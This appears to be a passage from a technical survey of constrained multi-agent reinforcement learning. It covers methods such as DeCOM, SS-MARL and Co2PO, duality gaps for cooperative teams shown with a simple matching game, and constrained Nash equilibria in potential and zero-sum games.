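On the simulated walking robots, MAFOCOPS, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian all stayed within the cost limits, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. Its advantage over MACPO was clear when six agents shared control of one robot. The limits weren't very strict, since Zhao and colleagues set them at half the cost that ordinary methods incurred after a million samples. Each agent also had only one cost, so the experiments don't test how MAFOCOPS handles several.

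### Sharing intended actions

In DeCOM, agents tell each other what they plan to do before they do it. Each agent has two networks. The first proposes a base action, which the agent sends to its neighbours. The second looks at the agent's own proposal and those of its neighbours, and calculates a correction:

final action = base action + scale × correction

Two cars at the junction could both propose to drive on, and each could then slow down when it received the other's proposal. But neither would have information about how the other had corrected its action, so both might stop, or each might rely on the other to stop.

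The first network learns only to raise the team's reward, while the second learns only to reduce whichever team-average cost is furthest over its limit, so the method needs no multipliers. Yang and colleagues prove that, with the first network held fixed, the second gets close to meeting the limits if suitable corrections exist, the step sizes are small and the loss is smooth. In training, however, the first network keeps changing, and the evidence that the whole process settles down comes from experiments.

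The largest experiment used about a million ride-hailing orders from Chengdu to simulate a fleet of 500 vehicles. The simulation had two limits, one on the mismatch between where idle vehicles were and where customers wanted them, and one on unfairness in drivers' incomes.

| Method | Revenue | Mismatch (limit 90) | Unfairness (limit 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 18,945 | 100.29 | 74.57 |
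| Lagrangian | 18,819 | 103.22 | 82.54 |
| DeCOM, no communication | 19,005 | 97.33 | 70.40 |
| DeCOM | 19,287 | 89.11 | 62.99 |

Yang and colleagues describe both limits as met, but by their own figures DeCOM exceeded the unfairness limit by 5%. It still had the highest revenue and the smallest violations of the methods compared. This task may be unusual because its constraints helped the team's main goal, since sending vehicles to where the customers are also brings in money.

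Communication doesn't always help. In a smaller task, three treasure hunters and a bank had to limit their time in three unsafe regions. DeCOM met all three limits with and without communication, and earned slightly more reward without it. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent can avoid an unsafe region by itself, whereas fairness depends on what the other agents do.

### Larger teams

A standard policy network takes an input of fixed length, so a policy trained with three agents usually can't run with four. Du and colleagues' method, SS-MARL, uses a graph network instead. Agents, obstacles and goals are points in the graph, and lines connect each agent to what it can see or communicate with. However many connections there are, the network combines the information from them into a summary of fixed length. Repeating this step lets information from agents further away reach each agent.

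SS-MARL also extends MACPO's recovery step to several constraints. This step leaves out costs that are within their limits and lowers a weighted sum of the others, with weights that grow exponentially with the size of the violation. If two costs are 1 and 3 over their limits, the weights are about 12% and 88%. In units a tenth the size, the same violations would be 10 and 30, and the second would get nearly all the weight.

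A recovery step that lowers a weighted sum of costs can still raise one of them. For example, if the earlier pair of opposing gradients, (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.44), have weights of 12% and 88%, the step raises the first cost even though that cost is already over its limit. Kim and colleagues' gradient integration avoids this by requiring every cost that is over its limit to fall.

Du and colleagues trained agents to reach separate goals without colliding, with a limit of one expected collision per agent per episode. With three agents, SS-MARL averaged 2.06 collisions, and all agents reached their goals in every test. The better of two MACPO versions averaged 7.72 collisions and succeeded in 87% of tests. With nine agents, SS-MARL still had far fewer collisions than MACPO, but all nine of its agents reached their goals in only 3% of tests.

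In the main transfer result, a policy trained with three agents succeeded in over 90% of tests with 96 agents, with fewer than five collisions per agent. The test episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 100, which gave the agents more time to arrive. Doubling the collision limit to match gives only 2, so the larger team may have exceeded it. The simulated area also grew with the number of agents, so 96 agents may not have been much more crowded than three. The test therefore supports training a small team and deploying a large one at similar density.

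### Warning other agents

Patel and Truong argue that many violations in cooperative teams come from poor timing or from not knowing what others intend. In their method, Co2PO, each agent predicts from its own observations whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard with a summary of its state, its intended movement, a signal about yielding and the predicted risk. Before choosing their actions, other agents read up to three messages from the agents whose states are most similar to their own.

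Training applies a multiplier to the team's cost. It also teaches the agents to predict costs correctly and adds a small penalty for writing on the blackboard, so that they don't fill it with needless warnings.

Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on four tasks in which several agents shared control of a running robot and had a cost limit of 25. They compared each method's highest reward among checkpoints where its average cost was within the limit. Co2PO averaged 1,709 and MAPPO-Lagrangian 1,593, a difference of 7%. However, Co2PO's peak cost during training averaged 231, more than nine times the limit, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 2.

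Co2PO also ended with an average cost of 12.30, compared with 1.54 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Some of its extra reward may come from using more of the permitted cost, which a less cautious multiplier setting could also do. Tests that removed parts of the method give better evidence that the messages helped. On one four-legged robot task, the reward fell from 1,468 to 1,365 without the blackboard and to 1,284 when agents wrote at every step. Without training in predicting costs, the reward fell to 566 and the final cost rose above the limit.

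The benefit didn't extend to harder navigation tasks, in which several ant-like robots had to reach goals in a shared space. On the two versions where the robots incurred costs, none of the five methods, including Co2PO, met the cost limit at any checkpoint. Co2PO ended with costs of about 79 and 71, roughly three times the limit.

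## Why can the standard Lagrangian method fail for a team?

MAPPO-Lagrangian and Co2PO both use multipliers to enforce a team's constraints, but Paternain and colleagues proved the zero duality gap only for a single agent. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) proved in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that teams have no such guarantee. Even when all agents share one reward and some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the lowest upper bound on reward that the multipliers can give may be well above the highest reward the team can achieve within those limits.

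A team without constraints has no duality gap, so the gap comes from combining constraints with several agents. Constraints can make it necessary to randomise, and agents that randomise independently can't produce every joint distribution over their actions.

### A matching game

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, once. The team earns 1 if the choices match and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 must play each action with probability at least 0.4, so neither action can have probability above 0.6. Playing 0 incurs one cost and playing 1 incurs another, each with a limit of 0.6.

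If the agents could toss one coin and both play the result, they would always match and earn 1. Agent 1 would play each action half the time, which is within both limits.

Without a shared coin, agent 1 plays 0 with probability p and agent 2 plays 0 with probability q, and the expected reward is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Agent 2 does best by always playing whichever action agent 1 plays more often. The reward is then the probability of that action, which can't exceed 0.6. So the best product policy earns 0.6, for example with p = 0.6 and q = 1. Slater's condition holds because p = 0.5 puts both costs strictly below their limits.

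Now put a multiplier λ₁ on agent 1's playing 0 and λ₂ on its playing 1. A mismatch is never the best choice, so the ceiling on reward is the larger of two values:

both play 0: 1 − 0.4λ₁ + 0.6λ₂

both play 1: 1 + 0.6λ₁ − 0.4λ₂

Their average is 1 + 0.1(λ₁ + λ₂), so the larger of the two is never below 1, and it equals 1 when both multipliers are zero. The dual value is therefore 1. The best feasible reward is 0.6, so the duality gap is 0.4.

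Suppose the step size is 0.1, the multipliers start at zero, and both agents play 0 in the first round. This raises λ₁ to 0.04, so both play 1 in the second round. That brings λ₁ back to zero and raises λ₂ to 0.04, so both play 0 again. In every round, the agents match and agent 1 breaks a limit.

The delivery robot also cycled between actions, but at the correct multipliers its best feasible mix tied with the other policies. In the matching game, no multipliers make a feasible product policy optimal. Whatever the multipliers, the best policy always matches, and independent agents can guarantee a match only if neither randomises.

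### Where the single-agent proof breaks

The single-agent proof averages the occupancy measures of two policies and relies on the result being the occupancy measure of some policy. For a team, x(s, a) is the discounted frequency of state s together with the joint action a. Chen and colleagues show that x comes from a product policy only if, for every agent m, it satisfies:

x(s, a) × x(s) = x(s, aₘ) × x(s, a₋ₘ)

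Here x(s) is the total frequency of the state, x(s, aₘ) is the frequency of the state with agent m's action, and x(s, a₋ₘ) is its frequency with all the other agents' actions. In the matching game, "both always play 0" and "both always play 1" each satisfy this condition. Their average does not, because it gives each matched pair a frequency of 0.5, which makes the left side 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the right side 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This average is the shared coin, which is not a product policy, so the set of occupancy measures that the team can reach is not convex.

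These equations contain products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time, and they cite earlier work arguing that the general class is probably NP-complete.

Their proof also reveals how large the gap is. Once the multipliers are fixed, the team faces an ordinary problem with no limits. Such a problem always has a best policy that is deterministic, and independent agents can carry out any deterministic joint policy. The ceiling is therefore the same for the team as for a central controller that picks every agent's action. The controller is a single agent, so its lowest ceiling equals its best feasible reward. It follows that:

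duality gap = best reward with coordinated randomness − best reward with independent randomness

In the matching game the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The gap disappears if at least one optimal coordinated policy is a product policy. This holds at the junction from the previous section, because a central controller can't earn more than the 1.04 that the two drivers can earn independently.

### The published example

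Chen and colleagues use a repeated version of the game with a discount factor of 1/2, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2. The team again earns 1 for each match. There are two safety scores, one that counts the times both agents play 0 and one that counts the times both play 1. Each discounted total must be at least 1/8. (A floor on a score is the same as a limit on its negative.)

A total of 1/8 is one sixteenth of the maximum, so the agents need to meet on each action only about 6% of the time. With a shared coin, they can do this and still earn the full reward of 2. Without one, they do best when both play 0 a quarter of the time, or both play it three quarters of the time. They then meet on the rarer action one sixteenth of the time, but they mismatch 37.5% of the time. The reward falls to 5/4, so even this very mild requirement leaves a gap of 3/4, more than a third of the full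 reward.

This example depends on the model's restriction that policies may use only the current state. If the agents could also count steps, both could play 1 for the first three steps and 0 from then on. The first score would total 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4 and the second 1.75, the agents would never mismatch, and the gap would disappear. Counting helps because both agents can condition on the same step number, but it doesn't help in the one-step matching game.

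Other shared information can play the same role. If the state includes a random bit that both agents see, such as whether the last customer's order number was odd, they can match by copying it. The gap may therefore be small in principle in a warehouse with many noisy sensor readings, provided the agents see the same readings and learn to use noise that is otherwise irrelevant to the task.

### What the primal-dual method guarantees

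Chen and colleagues analyse a version of the primal-dual method that nearly solves the team's problem at the current multipliers in every round, then updates the multipliers and keeps each below a cap. After T rounds it outputs the policy from one round chosen at random. They state that its reward falls short of the best product policy's by at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T. For the constraints, their bound is:

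Σ capₖ × (expected violation of constraint k) ≤ (a term that shrinks as 1/√T) + 2Δ

Δ is the duality gap, so more training doesn't remove the second term. Earlier studies of primal-dual methods for teams had proved only that these methods converge to points where the gradient is zero, which doesn't establish how far the final policy violates its constraints.

The constant in this bound is too small even for the published example. The example satisfies Slater's condition with a margin of 3/8, and for that margin the theorem sets both caps at about 14.7. In every round, the policy has both agents play 0 or both play 1, so it misses one of the two floors by 1/8. The bound's left side therefore stays at about 14.7 × 1/8 = 1.83, while its right side falls towards 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. The error arises because the proof compares the learner's multipliers with a reference set that changes from round to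 round, but this comparison is valid only if the set stays fixed.

The bound does hold for the average over all rounds. A stronger result also holds for that average, which approaches the central controller's best reward while meeting the limits. This is because the team's ceiling equals the controller's, so the usual single-agent argument applies. In the example, both agents play 0 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, so the average reward is 2 and each average safety score is 1, far above the floor of 1/8. Training does find the coordinated solution, but spreads it over many policies, and an engineer who deploys any one of them may get a team that breaks a limit all the time.

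### Dropping the multipliers

Chen and colleagues also propose a method without multipliers, which extends CRPO to teams. At each update it works as follows:

1. Go through the safety scores in random order and estimate each one.
2. Stop at the first score that is below its floor by more than a tolerance, and make it the target. If there is none, make the reward the target.
3. Each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by exp(αQ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

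Q is the expected total of the target if the agent takes that action now and the other agents keep their current policies, and α is the step size. All agents update at the same time, so every new joint policy is a product policy. Stopping at the first violated score takes less computation than the original CRPO, which estimates every score.

This method never uses the dual problem, so its bounds don't include the duality gap. They do include the advantage gap ζ, which measures the error that arises because each agent evaluates its own action as if the other agents weren't changing. This gap is the largest difference, over all states, joint actions and policies, between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the agents' separate advantages.

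In the matching game, suppose both agents play 1. If they switched to 0 together, the reward wouldn't change, so the joint advantage is 0. If either switched alone, the team would lose 1, so the separate advantages add up to −2 and the advantage gap is 2. This gap is zero only when the expected total is a sum of separate terms, one per agent. In that case no agent's best action depends on what the others do at that moment, which is true of few tasks that need a team.

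With M agents and T updates, the reward shortfall and the violation both shrink as √(M/T), down to a remainder proportional to ζ/(1 − γ)², where ζ is the largest advantage gap among the safety scores. For the violation, the remainder is 2ζ/(1 − γ)², or 20,000ζ when γ = 0.99. No score can total more than 100, so if ζ is above 0.005, the guarantee allows any possible violation. However, the method needs fewer samples than the primal-dual method. Halving the part of the error that training can remove takes about 16 times as many samples, compared with slightly more than 32 times for the primal-dual method.

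### Each method fails where the other succeeds

On the published example, the primal-dual method never produces a feasible policy. Chen and colleagues prove that the method without multipliers ends up close to the best product policy, in which each agent plays 0 a quarter of the time. In their simulations, five starting policies led to nearly the same result, and the team met both floors after about 2,500 updates.

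The proof covers only starting policies fairly near the solution. If both agents start by playing each action half the time, which is a natural default, neither gains by favoring one action over the other. This policy meets both floors, so the method updates it only to raise the reward. Those updates are zero, so the policy doesn't change and the team earns 1 instead of 5/4.

The second example keeps the reward for matching but has a single safety score, which also counts matches and must be at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. The primal-dual method solves it in one round. With the multiplier at zero, the method looks for the policy with the highest reward. That policy is to match every time, which also meets the safety requirement.

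The other method can fail completely. Suppose agent 1 starts by playing 0 with probability 0.7 and agent 2 with probability 0.3. Agent 1's partner mostly plays 1, so agent 1 moves towards 1. Agent 2's partner mostly plays 0, so agent 2 moves towards 0. Their probabilities of playing 0 change at the same rate in opposite directions, so they always add up to 1. The score is 4p(1 − p), where p is agent 1's probability of playing 0. It can't exceed 1, so the team never reaches the floor.

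The primal-dual failure is more worrying than the second one because it doesn't depend on the starting policy and better estimates don't help. The second failure happens only if the starting probabilities add up to exactly 1 and the estimates have no error. A small sampling error would tip both agents towards the same action, and further updates would then pull them together.

### Two papers that report no gap

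Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, reached the opposite conclusion. A POMDP is a decision process in which agents see only part of the state. They prove that the duality gap is zero for a cooperative team with constraints if each agent has finitely many actions, the possible observations can be listed, the constraint costs are bounded and the cost to be minimised is bounded from below. Their companion paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), repeats the result and builds a primal-dual learning framework on it.

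The conflicting results allow different kinds of policies. Khan and Subramanian let each agent use the time, everything it has observed and its own past actions, while Chen and colleagues allow only the current state. This difference matters for the published example, where the gap disappears if the agents can also use a step counter.

It doesn't matter for the matching game. The game fits Khan and Subramanian's model if the agents play once and then move to a state where nothing further happens. At the first step the agents have no history to use, and both papers state explicitly that agents randomise without common randomness. The best the team can do is therefore still 0.6, while the dual value is still 1. The game meets every condition of the theorem but has a gap of 0.4, so the theorem is false as stated.

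The mistake in the first paper's proof concerns the meaning of an average. The proof lets each agent draw a complete policy at random before the start, independently of the others. It then uses a minimax theorem, which needs the set of such draws to be convex and the Lagrangian to be convex on that set. There are two ways to average "both play 0" with "both play 1":

- Average the joint draws. This gives the shared coin, for which the Lagrangian is the average of the two original values, but the agents' draws are no longer independent, so the average lies outside the set.
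- Average each agent's draw separately. This stays inside the set, but the agents now match only half the time, and the Lagrangian is worse than the average of the two original values.

The theorem needs both properties for the same kind of average. The mathematical repair is simple. If the agents may draw their policies jointly, the set is convex, the Lagrangian is linear on it, and the rest of the argument holds. But this gives the agents the common randomness that Khan and Subramanian excluded. Without it, their learning framework may still work well on particular tasks, but it has no general guarantee.

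### Can a shared random signal close the gap?

Suppose the collision probability at the junction must be at most 0.04, and each driver must also enter at least 40% of the time. If the two drivers decide independently, they collide with probability at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so no product policy is feasible. With a shared signal, such as a traffic light that lets each driver enter alone half the time, both enter often enough and never collide.

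In general, if all agents see the full state and receive the same random number at every step, they can reproduce any policy of a central controller. Each agent works out which joint action the number selects and plays its own part. The team then has zero gap, as the controller does. If the agents see only parts of the state, sharing a random number still closes the gap, but their best reward may be lower than that of a controller that sees the full state.

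The signal can be very small. With m limits, a central controller needs to mix at most m + 1 deterministic policies, so the agents can store a common list and draw one entry at the start of each run. Ten robots with two limits each need at most 21 joint policies, and a five-bit message can identify one. The robots could also load the same sequence of random draws before deployment and communicate nothing during the run, if they all know which run they are on. As with any mixture, the limits hold only on average.

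The agents also come to depend on the signal. Suppose driver B sometimes misses the light and then enters at random with probability 0.5. The collision probability is 0.25 whenever B misses the light, so B can miss at most 16% of signals before the team exceeds its limit of 0.04. A designer who relies on a shared signal needs a safe default, such as stopping, for when the signal fails.

The multipliers can serve as the signal. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a team in which each agent's policy takes only the multipliers and that agent's own state as inputs. In the matching game, both agents switch between 0 and 1 together if the multipliers keep changing after training, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. They always match, and over many rounds agent 1 plays each action half the time. This works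 only if every agent has the same multipliers at the same moment, so someone has to add up the team's costs and send out the result.

### When no central computer holds the multipliers

*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) gives each agent its own copy of the multipliers. At every step, an agent averages its copy with those of its neighbours in a communication network, then raises or lowers it according to the costs it has recorded itself. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the copies converge to the same values, so the team does not need a central computer, even in training. Each agent still has to see the full state and everyone's actions.

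They accept that the team may have a duality gap and include it in their analysis of how far the final policy falls short of the best one. They prove that the team meets every limit if the multipliers settle strictly between zero and the cap. But the convergence proof assumes that each set of multipliers leads to exactly one policy, which changes smoothly as the multipliers change. The matching game breaks this assumption. At equal multipliers, "both play 0" and "both play 1" are equally good, and a tiny change in the multipliers switches the best policy from one to the other. The proof that the team meets every limit therefore doesn't cover the kind of problem in which the duality gap makes the method fail.

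*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces communication further. Each agent uses information only from agents within a fixed number of links of it, assuming that influence fades quickly with distance. The error from ignoring more distant agents then shrinks exponentially as that number grows. Every agent has its own safety constraint, which is stricter than a limit on the team's average.

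Their guarantee avoids the gap because it covers only convergence to a first-order stationary point, where small changes to the policies bring no improvement to first order. They note that finding the optimum is NP-hard in general. In the matching game, two agents that each toss their own fair coin are at a first-order stationary point. They meet both limits and earn 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the best independent policy and 1 with a shared coin.

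## What counts as a solution when the learners have different goals?

The agents in the previous section mostly shared one reward, so the best joint policy was the feasible one with the highest reward. When two delivery companies run robots in the same warehouse, each robot i has its own reward Jᵢ, and a change that helps one robot can hurt the other. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium instead of a best policy. An equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy.

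In a constrained Nash equilibrium, the joint policy π meets every limit, and no agent can gain by a change of its own policy that keeps the constraints satisfied. For each agent i:

Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(π) for every πᵢ′ that keeps the constraints satisfied

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. An ε-equilibrium relaxes the equilibrium condition, so that an agent may be able to gain up to ε.

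In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses from a fixed set of policies. When agents share a limit, one agent's choices change what the others may do. For example, a car can enter a junction more often if other cars enter it less. An equilibrium under a shared limit is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) extends this concept to games with many steps.

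Definitions of a solution differ in which limits an agent must respect when it changes its policy. In Altman and Shwartz's *Constrained Markov Games* (2000), an agent considers only its own limits, so a driver may run more red lights even if this pushes another driver over a limit. Alatur and colleagues require every agent to respect every limit. Both definitions leave out what would stop an agent from breaking a limit when doing so would increase its reward.

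### Sharing a fixed amount

Suppose robots A and B each get a reward equal to the noise they make, and their total noise may not exceed 1. If A makes 0.3 and B makes 0.5, either could gain by making more, so this is not an equilibrium. Once the total is exactly 1, neither can make more unless the other makes less. Every split that adds up to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, including 1 for A and 0 for B.

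An equilibrium is thus not guaranteed to be fair, unique or high in total reward. In the earlier junction example, the two drivers stuck at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 were at a constrained equilibrium, although another feasible policy would have had about twice the total reward.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

Altman and Shwartz proved that a stationary equilibrium, in which each agent's policy depends only on the current state, exists under three conditions:

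- The game has finitely many states and actions.
- If any agent counts long-run average costs instead of discounted ones, every stationary joint policy leads to a single group of states that the game keeps revisiting.
- Whatever the other agents do, each agent has a policy that keeps its costs strictly below its limits.

The last condition is a stronger form of Slater's condition. It prevents an agent's set of feasible policies from changing abruptly when the others change slightly, which would break the proof. The condition is demanding, and the noise example doesn't meet it, because A can't bring the total strictly below 1 if B uses the whole amount. That game still has equilibria, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

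It is harder to prove that an equilibrium exists outside this setting. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) notes that no general existence result covers undiscounted total rewards, even when the state space is countable. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) studies a special class of games in which each player contributes separately and additively to the rewards and transition probabilities.

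### Games with a potential function

Even when an equilibrium exists, learners may be unable to find it efficiently. Most of the positive results concern constrained Markov potential games, which Alatur and colleagues introduced. In these games a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every agent's incentives. When one agent changes its policy and the others don't, its own reward changes by exactly as much as Φ:

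Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π)

If all agents share one reward, that reward is the potential. A traffic game can also have a potential. Suppose each of three cars picks one of two roads and loses 1 for every car on its road, including itself. A road with k cars adds 1 + 2 + … + k to a total, and the potential Φ is minus that total. If all three cars are on one road, each loses 3 and Φ is −6. If one car moves to the empty road, its loss falls to 1 and Φ rises to −4, so the car's reward and Φ both rise by 2.

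Alatur and colleagues prove that the feasible joint policy with the highest potential is an equilibrium. No agent can gain by a permitted change, because any such gain would also raise the potential, which is already at its maximum.

The potential does not measure fairness. In the noise example, Φ is x + y, and every full split maximises it. If A's reward is 2x instead of x, the potential becomes 2x + y, and giving everything to A maximises it. If B's reward then changes to 3y, giving everything to B maximises the potential, even if the only change is the unit in which B's owner measures reward.

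### Taking turns

Maximising Φ directly is difficult because the agents usually don't know it and the limits couple their policies. Alatur and colleagues instead propose coordinate ascent, which starts from a feasible joint policy and repeats these steps:

1. Each agent works out its best feasible policy while the others keep theirs fixed.
2. The agents compare their gains and adopt only the change with the largest gain.
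3. They stop when no agent can gain more than ε/2.

When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent CMDP, so primal-dual methods are sound. Every accepted change raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most nH, so the method ends within 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, ten steps per episode and ε = 0.1, the limit is 400 rounds, and both agents solve a CMDP in each round.

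The agents need a lot of information and coordination. In the basic version, they must know the transition probabilities, their own rewards, the costs and one another's policies, and they must start from a feasible policy. With one limit, they can find such a policy by minimising the cost as a central controller would, because some deterministic policy achieves the minimum and independent agents can carry it out. With several limits, finding a feasible policy may be computationally hard.

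Every later policy must be feasible too. If a small solver error leads A to use 1.01 in the noise example while B uses 0, B can't repair the violation, and the process may get stuck there.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε³ if the agents have a simulator they can query in any state. It grows as 1/ε⁵ if they can learn only by acting and must stay safe while doing so. Halving ε therefore multiplies the two bounds by 8 and 32, while doubling the horizon H multiplies them by about 256 and 1,024. Both bounds cover only one constraint, a restriction that comes from the CMDP solvers. They also hold only if every agent has a policy strictly within the limit whatever the others do or, for safe learning, whatever feasible policies the others follow. The noise example does not meet this condition.

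### Learning without turns

Competing companies may refuse to take turns updating or to reveal their policies. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method in which all agents update at once. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost, but not the other agents' actions.

The method approaches the constrained problem through a series of easier ones. From the current joint policy πₜ, each of these is:

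maximise Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) subject to C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ d

The squared distance is a proximal term that discourages large moves. With a small enough η, it also gives the problem a single solution that gradient steps can approach. The slack β keeps the policy slightly inside the limit. To solve each problem, the agents switch between steps that raise their own rewards and steps that lower the shared cost, much as CRPO does. No agent needs to know the potential Φ, because the gradient of its own reward with respect to its policy equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy.

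The algorithm and the starting point determine how much each learner gets. In the noise example, suppose A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.3. Under coordinate ascent, each could gain 0.5, and whichever wins the tie takes all the spare noise, so A and B end at either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.8. Under simultaneous proximal steps, both rise, A to just under 0.45 and B to just under 0.55.

Jordan and colleagues assume that the starting point is strictly feasible and that each of the easier problems can meet its limit by a minimum margin. They also assume all agents incur the same cost, since each agent must be able to tell whether the limit holds. The number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁴ with exact gradients. With sampled data, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε requires 128 times as many samples.

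At least one joint policy visited during training is guaranteed to be an ε-equilibrium, although for the sampled version of the algorithm this holds in expectation. The guarantee doesn't identify which one, and the algorithm returns the last policy, which may not be an ε-equilibrium. The analysis also requires all agents to pick the same randomly chosen intermediate policy at the end of each proximal step, which they could do with a shared random seed. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that having all agents run the same algorithm may itself count as implicit coordination.

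### Do multipliers work after all?

Adding λ times a shared cost to every agent's penalty turns a constrained potential game into an unconstrained one, for which good algorithms exist. Alatur and colleagues show why this can fail. In their example two agents share the following reward, and the cost is 1 when both play 2 and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.5:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
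|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 4 |

The best independent policies play 2 about 71% of the time and earn 3.09. The lowest upper bound the multiplier can give is 3.5, at λ = 1, where "both play 1" and "both play 2" tie, but "both play 2" breaks the limit.

The method can fail even without the gap. If mismatched choices earn 3 instead of 2, the ceiling and the best feasible reward are both 3.5, but every policy scores the same at λ = 1. In one of these policies, each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. This policy is feasible, but it is not an equilibrium because either agent could gain by always playing 2.

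In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (AAAI 2025), Feng, Dorothy and Fu reach a more favourable conclusion. They state that the duality gap is zero if every agent can bring the shared cost below the limit by a fixed margin, whatever the others do. To check this condition, they have each agent play a game in which it tries to lower the cost while all the others together try to raise it.

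Their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium at the current multiplier, updates the multiplier and repeats. After T rounds, it picks one round's policy at random, with later rounds more likely to be chosen. They state that each agent's possible gain from deviating and the expected violation both shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, apart from a remainder that depends on the error in each round's equilibrium. The algorithm doesn't need a feasible starting point, unlike the method of Jordan and colleagues.

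The extra assumption doesn't reconcile the two papers. In the example above, either agent can cut the cost to 0 by playing 1, so the assumption holds with a margin of 0.5, yet the gap is about 0.41. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof contains essentially the same mistake as Khan and Subramanian's, because it treats the set of joint distributions that independent agents can produce as convex.

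The bound on violations fails on the same example. Suppose the agents find the equilibrium with the higher potential in every round. They both play 2 while the multiplier is below 1 and both play 1 while it is above. Once the multiplier reaches 1, they alternate between the two, and half the rounds exceed the limit by 0.5. The expected violation of a randomly drawn policy stays near 0.25 however long training lasts. Giving later rounds more weight doesn't help because the alternation never stops. Like the proof of Chen and colleagues' bound, this proof compares the learner's multiplier with a reference value that changes between rounds.

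Part of the confusion comes from the solution concept. Feng and colleagues adapt their duality proof from work by Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) on correlated equilibria, but they define a solution as a product policy. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) describes a correlated equilibrium with a referee who draws a joint action and recommends to each agent its own part. The recommendations form an equilibrium if no agent can gain by ignoring its own while the others follow theirs. In the example, a referee could recommend "both play 1" half the time and "both play 2" the other half. The agents would earn 3.5 with an average cost of exactly 0.5, and neither would gain by disobeying. Multipliers suit this kind of solution, but agents that act independently can't carry it out.

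### When one player's gain is the other's loss

A pursuer and an evader usually have no common potential, because whatever helps one hurts the other. Jordan and colleagues list a 2023 result for such zero-sum games among the few with finite-time guarantees. It concerns two players who learn over T episodes of L steps each. Regret measures the total reward lost compared with a benchmark strategy. Both the regret and the total constraint violation grow at most in proportion to:

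(|X| + |Y|) × L × √(T(|A| + |B|))

Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions of one player, and |Y| and |B| are those of the other. Because the total grows with the square root of T, the average per episode shrinks as 1/√T. If each player has 10 states and 5 actions, and each episode has 10 steps, then ignoring constant factors, the expression averages 6.3 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.63 after a million. A bound on the total doesn't guarantee that any particular episode stays within the limit.

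The result assumes independent transitions, meaning each player's next state depends only on its own state and action. Each player then has its own convex set of occupancy measures, which the other can't affect. The expected reward is linear in each player's occupancy measure when the other's is fixed, which is the structure minimax theorems need. Each player's reward can still depend on what the other does, but the assumption excludes cases where one robot blocks another's path or pushes it aside.

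### Prices that keep changing

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires neither a potential function nor opposed goals. It uses a Lagrangian game, in which each agent's reward includes a penalty for its costs, weighted by the current Lagrange multipliers, and no separate limits apply. The agents solve this game, follow the solution for a fixed number of steps and update the multipliers from the costs they incur. The new multipliers define the next game.

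Their main result is that the sequence of solutions forms a nonstationary Nash solution of the original constrained game. "Nonstationary" means that an agent's policy for the same state changes over time. As in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' single-agent method, the multipliers have to keep changing while the agents run.

The noise example illustrates this. Each robot can choose any amount from 0 to 1, the price starts at 0.95, and the step size is 0.1. At that price both robots use 1, so the total is 2 and the price rises to 1.05. Now neither uses any, and the price falls back to 0.95. Each robot averages 0.5 and the total averages 1, but the noise is twice the limit in every second round.

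The shares here are equal because the rewards are equal. If A's reward is 2x, A still uses 1 when the multiplier is 1.05, while B uses nothing. The total then equals the limit of 1, so the multiplier stops changing and A keeps everything.

The method is general but computationally demanding, because the agents need an equilibrium of a new game in every round. Feng and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium is in general PPAD-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all cases. The Lagrangian approach is therefore most practical when these games have a structure, such as a potential, that makes them easier to solve.

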